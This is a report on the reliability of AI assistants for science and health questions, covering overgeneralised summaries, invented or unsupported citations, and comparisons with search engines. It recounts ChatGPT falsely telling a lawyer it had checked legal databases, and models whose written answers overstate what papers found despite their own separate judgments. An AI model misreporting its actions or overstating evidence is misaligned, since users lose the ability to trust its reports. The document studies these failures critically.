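The test for consensus transfers much better, because it concerns the scientists rather than whoever reports their views. A user can ask an assistant for the latest review or a national academy's statement, then open it. But Anderson's searcher saw a list of sources and followed links from it, while someone who reads only the AI summary now at the top of many results pages relies on the assistant's account of what experts think. Anderson advised laypeople to suspend judgment where no consensus exists, and that advice would usually apply to a single new trial of a salt substitute.

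### Why checking familiar facts can mislead

Magnus argues that several of the strategies people use to judge what they read online fail with chatbots. The strategies Magnus considers include judging a source by its authority, its expert style, the plausibility of its claims, how it compares with other sources, and its accuracy on subjects the reader already knows.

That last strategy normally works because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. In 2023, Magnus tested ChatGPT 3.5 on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. When he asked about it directly, the chatbot replied that it had no information. When he first asked about a related and much-discussed argument, it often answered well, but the several paragraphs it then wrote about the thesis were often badly wrong. The good answers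 would have reassured a reader who knew the related argument, even though the chatbot was about to make serious errors.

In one exchange, ChatGPT attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the thesis's name that two of those attributions are wrong. Magnus therefore accepts that people have reason to reject an answer that seems implausible, but denies that an answer's plausibility is a reason to accept it. People usually signal when they are guessing, whereas a chatbot may state a guess as flatly as a fact.

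Part of Magnus's argument depends on how chatbots worked in 2023. Magnus cites two lawyers whom a judge fined for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Assistants that search the web can now open such sources and link to them, so a reader can consider how authoritative the linked page is.

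Magnus also holds that a chatbot can't be an authority because it has no concern for truth. But a thermometer has none either, and people rely on thermometers with good reason. The stronger objection is that an assistant's performance on one topic may be weak evidence of how it will perform on the next. Magnus concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly.

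### Whether known reliability is enough

A good record on many past cases might give a layperson good reason to trust an assistant. Sam Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have sound inductive grounds for doing so. Ning Fan replied that the opacity of these systems rules out trusting them. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. In a parallel debate about AI-based research, Peters (2024) denies in *Living with Uncertainty* that trust requires full transparency, and stresses that human thinking is opaque too. The history of aspirin offers some support for trust without explanation, since doctors prescribed it for decades before anyone understood how it worked.

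A source can be reliable without being perfect. Iizuka considers the objection that no clock is exactly right, so nobody is justified in relying on one. The reply is that a person who reads 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about five to two, and a small error does no harm. But rounding in this way requires some idea of how large the error is, and an assistant's error rate depends on the subject, the wording of the question and the version of the assistant. Magnus infers that a single reliability percentage for a chatbot would make no sense. This is a good argument against relying on one overall figure, but separate figures for different kinds of question could still make sense.

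A user's own judgment can also make up for an unreliable source. In a simple model, Iizuka supposes that a chatbot's statements are true with probability *a*, and that the user can tell true ones from false ones with probability *b*. If she believes only the statements that seem true to her, the chance that one of her resulting beliefs is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If a chatbot is right 60% of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she accepts will be right (0.54 / 0.58). If her judgment is no better than a coin toss, that falls to 60%. Iizuka leaves open how well people can filter AI answers in practice. A layperson's judgment is likely to be weakest on new research, because she has the least background knowledge to check the answer against.

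### An assistant that is right nine times in ten

A single accuracy figure can mislead users about how much to trust a particular answer. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of common, settled questions, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, and on 60% of questions about recent single studies. If six in seven questions are of the settled kind, its overall accuracy is (6 × 95% + 1 × 60%) / 7 = 90%. Over 700 questions, a user who trusts every answer at 90% would expect 60 errors on the settled questions and 10 on those about recent studies, but the assistant would make 30 and 40.

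| Kind of question | Asked | Right | Wrong | Her 90% trust is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and settled | 600 | 570 | 30 | 5 points too low |
| Recent single study | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 points too high |
| All | 700 | 630 | 70 | correct on average |

The layperson's average trust in the assistant matches its overall accuracy, but she is 30 points too confident in its answers about recent studies. Those studies account for one question in seven but 40 of the 70 errors. Her trust is not calibrated, because it does not match how often the assistant is right about each kind of question.

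If a layperson tested the assistant on facts she already knows, she would judge its accuracy on new studies less accurately than before. Those facts are mostly settled, so she should expect about 19 correct answers out of 20. If she then raises her trust to 95%, she will be 35 points too confident about new studies, where the assistant is right only 60% of the time.

The 90% figure also depends on the mix of questions. For a reader who mostly asks about science in the news, with five questions in seven about recent studies, the same assistant is right only 70% of the time.

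Knowing which questions are riskier would help a layperson decide what to check. Suppose she has time to look up 100 of the 700 answers, and that looking up an answer always exposes any mistake in it. She should expect to find 10 errors if she picks the answers at random, but she will find 40 if she looks up the 100 about recent studies.

### Telling the two kinds of question apart

To judge an answer, a layperson needs to know what evidence it rests on. The assistant could state whether its source is a guideline, a review of many trials or a single trial, and when it was published. If the assistant links to the source, she can usually confirm this from the title and first paragraph, even if she can't follow the statistics. A general notice that the assistant may make mistakes doesn't help her judge a particular answer, because the same notice appears under every answer.

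She also needs accuracy figures for each kind of question, with the model's version and the date of the test. Without them, she may know that an answer depends on one recent trial but not that the assistant is much less accurate on such questions. Company-wide averages and exam results don't give her these figures. Whoever publishes them should also describe the test questions, so that she can judge whether hers are similar.

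The assistant could instead attach a level of confidence to each answer. Heersmink and colleagues recommend this, and cite early evidence that developers can train models to recognise when their own output is false. These confidence levels need testing too. If they are accurate, about 60% of the answers marked "60%" will be right, both across all answers and among those about new studies.

Labels can be useful even if they are sometimes wrong. Suppose the assistant in the example labels each question as settled or recent, and gets the label right 90% of the time for both kinds, whether or not its answer is right. It would label 550 questions as settled and answer about 94% of them correctly. It would label 150 as recent and answer 74% of those correctly. A user who went by the labels would still be too confident about the recent studies labelled as settled, but there would be only ten of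 those.

The right diet for a rare kidney disorder may have been settled for decades, but an assistant may still do badly on it because few documents discuss it. Heersmink and colleagues point out that users can't tell which subjects a model's training data covers well, because developers disclose little about that data. Independent researchers can partly make up for this by testing assistants on rare and common subjects separately.

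## Whether an answer says what the study found

An answer is faithful if it says what its source says, no more and no less. It is accurate if it is true, whatever its source says. An assistant that correctly repeats a supplement seller's false claim about potassium is faithful but inaccurate, and the same can be true when it reports a retracted trial. An assistant that gives sound advice about kidneys but links to a page that never mentions them is accurate but unfaithful. Faithfulness is usually easier for a layperson to check, because it only requires comparing the sentence with the linked page.

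An answer about salt substitutes could misreport the research in several ways:

- It could cite a trial that doesn't exist.
- It could cite a real paper that doesn't support the sentence beside the link.
- It could report the fall in blood pressure but leave out that everyone in the trial was over 60 and had healthy kidneys.
- It could turn a correlation into a cause. If a survey found lower blood pressure among people who already buy the substitute, they might also exercise more, so the survey alone wouldn't show that the substitute lowers blood pressure.

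If an answer cites an invented trial, anyone who searches for the title will probably find that the trial doesn't exist. It is harder to notice when an answer leaves out a limit on a study's findings, because the answer still describes the right study.

### A test of 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often ten language models broaden a finding when they summarise it. The models produced 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some models also summarised 100 full medical articles, producing 600 summaries in total. Four of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2, were among the most widely used when the study began in January 2024. The other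 six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

Two researchers looked for three kinds of broad statement in each text's conclusions: generics, results in the present tense, and recommendations. A generic is a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". They counted a text as generalised if it contained any of the three. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first two.

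A sentence from the salt trial could pass through all three changes:

| Change | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The 400 trial participants who switched to the substitute had lower blood pressure than those who did not. |
| Quantity dropped | People who switched to the substitute had lower blood pressure than those who did not. |
| Past to present tense | People who switch to the substitute have lower blood pressure than those who do not. |
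| Description to recommendation | People should switch to the substitute. |

The study counts only present-tense sentences as generics, so the sentence becomes a full generic only when its tense changes. Each step changes a few words, but the last sentence could harm a reader with kidney disease. Shifts to a recommendation were the rarest change in the older models. When the researchers asked only for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts contained 51 shifts to a generic, 41 to the present tense and 5 to a recommendation.

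One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. In another of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, an abstract linked each additional healthy factor with a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents a correlation as a cause. Peters and Chin-Yee classified this as a change of tense because their scheme had no category for causal claims, so it would miss a causal exaggeration that kept the past tense.

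### Which models widened the findings

The medical abstracts allow the widest comparison. Of the 100 originals, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how many summaries did, first when the researchers only asked for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
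|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's headline figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Each percentage is the number of general summaries out of 100, minus the 20 abstracts that were already general. The lowest is DeepSeek's after a simple request (46 − 20), and the highest is LLaMA's after a request for accuracy (93 − 20). The rate was higher among the 80 cautious abstracts, which were the only ones a model could widen. After a simple request, LLaMA 3.3 widened 71 of them.

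Peters and Chin-Yee found that six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalise. The other four, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models, were not. But ChatGPT-4.5, in the first group, produced 41 generalised summaries, only one more than Claude 3.7 in the second. Claude 3.7 still produced twice as many as the original abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that it was faithful.

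Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, except with Claude 3.5. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. They tested only one such instruction, so a more specific one, such as "say who was studied and for how long", might work better. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many consumer apps don't offer that setting.

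Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones. The researchers suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to leave out qualifications, but the experiment did not test this.

### How human writers compare

For the 100 full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The models' summaries generalised significantly more than the articles, while the experts' summaries did not. The odds ratio for the models' summaries compared with the experts' was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison did not include any Claude models.

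The study's abstract described the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations, and Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, made a similar claim. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds rather than shares of summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, the models' share would be about 55%, less than three times as high. The release also said that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the researchers had compared the wording of summaries and originals without assessing whether the broader conclusions were true.

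University press releases often exaggerate what studies found. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them. They found exaggerated advice in 40%, exaggerated causal claims in 33%, and exaggerated conclusions about humans from animal research in 36%. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the resulting news stories did so too, compared with 17% when it didn't. For causal claims, the figures were 81% and 18%. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

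These percentages can't be compared directly with those for language models, because Sumner and colleagues counted different changes. Press officers often strengthened advice and causal claims, while the models mostly dropped quantities and changed tenses. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that experts writing for other experts may exaggerate less than press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding. Their comparison shows that some models did worse than careful specialists, but not that they did worse than the press releases and news stories that many people would otherwise read.

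### What readers take a generic to mean

The harm from a broad sentence depends partly on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) presented 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each person saw some conclusions as generics, some in the past tense, and some with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated on five-point scales how credible each conclusion was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave 50 responses to the same task.

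Laypeople rated generics as more widely applicable than specialists did, by 0.32 points compared with psychologists and 0.48 compared with biomedical researchers. The models' ratings were higher still, exceeding laypeople's by 0.25 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.53 for DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics' credibility more than a point higher than laypeople did. These ratings may help explain why models write generics so often, though they don't show that a model believes anything.

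The researchers also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its responses and DeepSeek in 4%. The reason given in some ChatGPT-5 responses was that hedging would make the message harder for non-experts to interpret.

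An assistant can therefore broaden a finding, and a lay reader can then broaden it further. The salt researchers might write about 400 participants, the assistant might turn this into "salt substitutes lower blood pressure", and the reader might apply that sentence to more people than a specialist would. Even a faithful copy can mislead if the researchers wrote a generic statement for colleagues who would read it narrowly.

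Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. This may not be enough, because laypeople in the later survey rated past-tense conclusions as only somewhat narrower than generics. The past tense didn't lower credibility ratings, and across all participants it raised them slightly. For the salt trial, saying that the researchers excluded people with kidney disease would probably help more, although the survey didn't test such sentences. Nearly all the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so the results may not hold for people with less education.

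### Whether a summary has to generalise

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee count ordinary summarising as error. A summary has to leave things out, and readers expect it to explain what a finding means as well as what happened to the participants. Scientists generalise too, often more boldly, in the discussion sections of their papers. Grawitch argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, so almost any interpretation looks like exaggeration when compared with them.

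Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified and useful, but their coding can't separate harmless generalizations from harmful ones. In one of their examples, a study's researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease, and Claude 3.5 wrote that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet. That is a much smaller change than calling a drug safe based on a 26-week comparison with a placebo.

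But a summary can leave things out without claiming more than the study found. A short summary of the salt trial can omit the brand of the substitute and the statistical method, and still keep the important limits in a few words, such as "in older adults with healthy kidneys". After a simple request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 of the 80 cautious medical abstracts (60%) and narrowed those of 3 of the 20 general ones (15%). If shortening merely introduced random changes, the two rates would be similar.

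Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but an assistant that can open only the abstract may still start from a stronger version of the finding and then generalize it further.

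### Whether newer models still do this

Developers have since released successors to all ten models in the 2025 test, and nobody appears to have repeated the full test on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the same three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not reliably produce the same kinds of generalisation. But Grawitch used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and called the check anecdotal.

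A larger test of newer models concerns a related mistake, overstating how closely earlier papers match a new research question. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from papers that a machine-learning conference had just accepted. The papers came out after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Zyskind then asked six models from the GPT-6 and Claude 5 series whether anyone had already studied each question. The models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had answered a question or differed from it in only one important way. In 34 of those cases, an AI grader found that the paper differed in several important ways.

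The models could usually recognise these mistakes. When Zyskind had them check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. Across 22 older and newer models, the more capable ones made better judgments, but what they wrote matched those judgments less closely.

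Most of the questions concerned machine learning, and AI models did the grading, so the experiment can't settle whether current assistants still turn medical results into generics. It does show that some of the most capable models of 2026 overstated what papers had done, and it suggests a remedy. Building Astra's answers from its separate judgments and paper checks raised the share of clear answers from 8% to 95%. When all six models worked from the same lists of papers, asking them to state their judgment first raised the share only from 52% to 63%.

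### Whether the cited source exists

Models without web search still invent many references. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In runs from April and July 2026, 55% of the responses named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in four large indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the share was 35%.

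Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often, 10% of the time, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, 21% of its references were invented. Ministral 3B, a small model, invented 98%. Models that named a real paper often got the details wrong, and the author list was correct in only about half of the references the researchers could verify. The test was demanding because it required a full reference from memory, and 50 of the passages had contained an invented reference when they were first published.

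Assistants that search have less need to invent references, but their citations may still fail to support what they say. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined answers from GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 to unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all of Qwen3.6's and DeepSeek-V4's citations were real. But of the 4,649 real citations from all three models, by one AI grader's count, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% did not support it at all. By another AI grader's count, the share that gave no support was 11%.

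### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

The best-known test of this problem is SourceCheckup, an automated method that Wu, Wu and colleagues describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). It splits an answer to a medical question into separate statements, downloads the cited pages and checks whether they support each statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that 50–90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

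Those two figures measure different things. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the study's preprint, counts a response as supported only if every statement in it is supported by at least one cited source. Most responses can therefore fail even when most of their statements are supported. For example, if an answer makes ten statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, only about 35% of such answers will pass.

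Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, by submitting 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They could check about half of the resulting 24,060 statements against a cited page, and an automatic classifier found support for 47% of that half. The classifier was stricter than human readers, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to 57%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. Of all the statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

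The questions came from a set designed to test medical chatbots, and many were longer and more complex than ordinary searches. Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier audit of simpler, non-medical questions in which only 11% of claims lacked support. They found almost no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' standards. One possible reason is that the model had learned much of the answer in training and did not depend on the pages it cited.

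Other systems have done better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an earlier evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These rates can't be used to rank the systems reliably, because the studies used different questions and checking methods. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that a checker that reads only the beginning of a cited passage can make the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is.

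When the link beside a claim doesn't support it, another page sometimes does. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found support for some of these claims at another link in the same answer, and for others on a page the assistant had found but never cited. Some claims had no support in any of the pages. A reader who opens only the nearest link can't tell these cases apart.

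*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports a claim, and whether it suits the user's circumstances. If an assistant linked to the salt trial for a woman with failing kidneys, the source could pass the first two tests but fail the third, because the researchers excluded people like her.

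## How accurate AI answers are, compared with search engines

An AI answer can match its sources and still be false, because the sources may be wrong. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, using a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in *Le Point*, which had never published one.

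Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, gave language models three passages from Google's results along with each health question. The models hardly ever failed when all three passages had the right answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong.

An answer can also be true without support from its sources. Agnoli and colleagues used physicians' criteria to score Google's AI Overviews for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no cited sources earned 40% of the available points, and those with sources earned 39%. A missing or unhelpful link is therefore weak evidence that a health answer is wrong, although it leaves the reader with nothing to check the answer against.

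How good an accuracy figure is depends on the source the person would otherwise have used. If an assistant gets 15% of health questions wrong, it helps someone who would otherwise have relied on web pages that get 25% wrong, but it may harm someone who would have asked a pharmacist.

### Health questions in search engines and language models

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues used 150 yes-or-no questions whose answers reflect medical consensus, such as whether evening primrose oil helps treat eczema. They entered each question into Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, collected the top 20 pages, and used a GPT-3 model to classify each page as answering yes, no or neither. They also asked seven language models without web search: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, Flan-T5 and two versions of GPT-3.

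The search results gave the correct answer 50–70% of the time, and the models were right about 80% of the time. The search engines did worse mostly because some pages gave no clear answer. Of the pages that did give one, 80–90% were right. In an interview for Finnegan's *Vaccine information* (2025), Fernández-Pichel said that around 10–15% of the models' responses were inaccurate, which is close to the error rate among pages with a clear answer.

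The researchers also simulated two kinds of searcher. One accepted the first clear answer, after about two results on average. The other read about five results, enough to find three clear answers, and went with the majority. The extra reading didn't reduce the number of wrong decisions. Both kinds did worse than the language models, partly because some searchers ran out of results before reaching a decision. But the simulated searchers gave a supplement seller's page as much weight as a hospital's, which a careful person might not do.

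On the few questions in the newest set that every model got wrong, an average of only 4% of the top ten Google results were correct, compared with 60% across the whole set. A user who distrusted a model's answer to one of these questions and searched Google instead would usually not have found a better one.

*Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026) reports a similar result with 45 questions in December 2024. Experts gave answers from five language models a median quality score of 4.0, compared with 3.5 for answers from three search engines.

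### False stories in chatbots, search results and AI summaries

These comparisons tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the models in Fernández-Pichel's main one had no web access. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR did not name the model versions. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six rejected the premise.

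On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the results pages of Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked the story most of the time, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

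NPR graded search engines leniently. It failed a results page only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with nine false links and one good one would pass, even though many people would click on a false one. This leniency makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, and it means that people who read the summaries may be no worse informed than people who click on links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

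The result applies best to scientific hoaxes. Like a propaganda story, an invented cancer cure is plainly false, and a search may find a fact-checker's rebuttal. An answer about the salt trial is more likely to err by omitting the kidney warning or overgeneralizing the finding. NPR's method would often miss such errors because it checked only each answer's gist and central factual claims. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is the case for many obscure supplements.

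Failure rates in such tests also depend on how researchers treat refusals. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots' rate of spreading false information had doubled in a year, according to NewsGuard. The Decoder reports that the ten largest tools repeated false claims in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. The share of claims they debunked must therefore have risen too, from about 51% to 65%. When refusals are excluded, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a real deterioration but much less than a doubling.

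### Google's AI Overviews by physicians' standards

More recently, in a September 2026 study, Agnoli and colleagues tested AI Overviews on questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' marking criteria for each one. An answer might gain seven points for saying that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 marked the answers. In a check on 3,000 examples, it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with each other.

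The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for something the overview left out, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. False or harmful statements were less common but could be serious. Physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22% of those overviews made at least one. One, for example, advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. When a question called for emergency care, 95% of the overviews recommended it with appropriate urgency.

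The physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than overviews, and this probably lowered the overviews' completeness scores. Agnoli and colleagues also didn't score the ordinary search results against the same criteria, so their test can't show whether someone who skipped the overview and read the top links would have been better informed.

In one comparison, Google's AI Overviews cited only 44% of the pages in Google's top five results and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline. Their sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, though the differences were small. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) was more favourable, concluding that overviews cite credible sources.

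### Tests on misinformation, vaccines and autism

For an audit in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025 about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, and many news reports in 2026 repeated the 20% figure. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises the audit. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm, so a true but incomplete answer could count.

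*AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions tested as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT 3.5 dated from November 2022 and was more than two years old when the researchers tested it. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, athletic performance and stem cells. This may be because official guidance covers vaccines thoroughly, while sellers write much of the online material about supplements.

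In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines and verified the reference answers against official guidance and published research. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the model sees the correct answer among the options, which a parent typing a question would not provide. The benchmark's main advantage is its range of languages, with 13% of the questions in Spanish and 16% in Chinese, because results in English may not hold in other languages. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, cite evidence that health answers are substantially less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English.

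*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compared models with people on 18 myths and 10 facts about autism. In May 2025, the researchers asked 178 people in Spain how far they agreed with each statement. They put the same statements to GPT-4 and to unspecified versions of Claude and Gemini. They reported an error rate of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models, and concluded that models perpetuate autism myths more than humans do.

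Their own detailed results cast doubt on that conclusion. On average, about 22% of the participants agreed with each myth and about 27% failed to agree with each fact, so the human error rate should be near 24%. The reported 36.2% is much closer to the participants' average agreement with all the statements, true and false, which is about 37%. If the researchers calculated the rate that way, they counted agreement with a true statement as an error, and the models' higher figure might partly reflect better knowledge. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't give the models' answers to each statement.

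### Different answers on different days

Most of these tests asked each system each question once. The fact-checking charity Full Fact instead asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report on the results, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff graded the answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested British topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

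Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. But in a handful of cases a chatbot gave inconsistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also presented outdated figures or policies as current, and sometimes described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. They could make the same mistakes with medical guidelines that differ between countries or were recently revised.

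Answers to the same question can vary because the system chooses each token partly at random and because a search may return different pages on different days. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about potassium correctly nine times out of ten. A researcher who asks once will probably mark it as correct, but one user in ten will get the wrong answer. Researchers can get a fair estimate of overall accuracy by asking each question in a large set once, but they can't tell which answers are unstable.

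Users can test a chatbot's answer by asking it to look at the evidence and sources a second time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better response when he does this.

### How the wording of a question changes the result

A language model continues the text it receives, so the wording of a question affects which answers are likely. One of Tiller's questions, "Which supplements are best for overall health?", assumes that some supplements are worth taking, so a list of products is a more natural reply than a statement that most healthy people don't need any. Further training to be helpful may strengthen this effect, as may a tendency to go along with a user's false premise.

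The *BMJ Open* researchers chose questions to strain the chatbots, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did better on closed questions, such as whether 5G causes cancer, which often have a single correct answer. Leading questions are good for finding weaknesses, but they can't show how often an average user gets bad advice. Such questions matter most for people who already half-believe a false claim and phrase their questions accordingly.

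Expert wording can make answers more accurate. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues asked their questions with no added context, with a non-expert context and with an expert context, which seemed to steer models toward reputable sources. On the newest questions, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 76% without context to 90% with the expert context. GPT-4's rose only from 86% to 88%, so better models may be less sensitive to wording, though GPT-4 scored only 68% on another set of questions even with the expert context. Few laypeople would think to add such a context.

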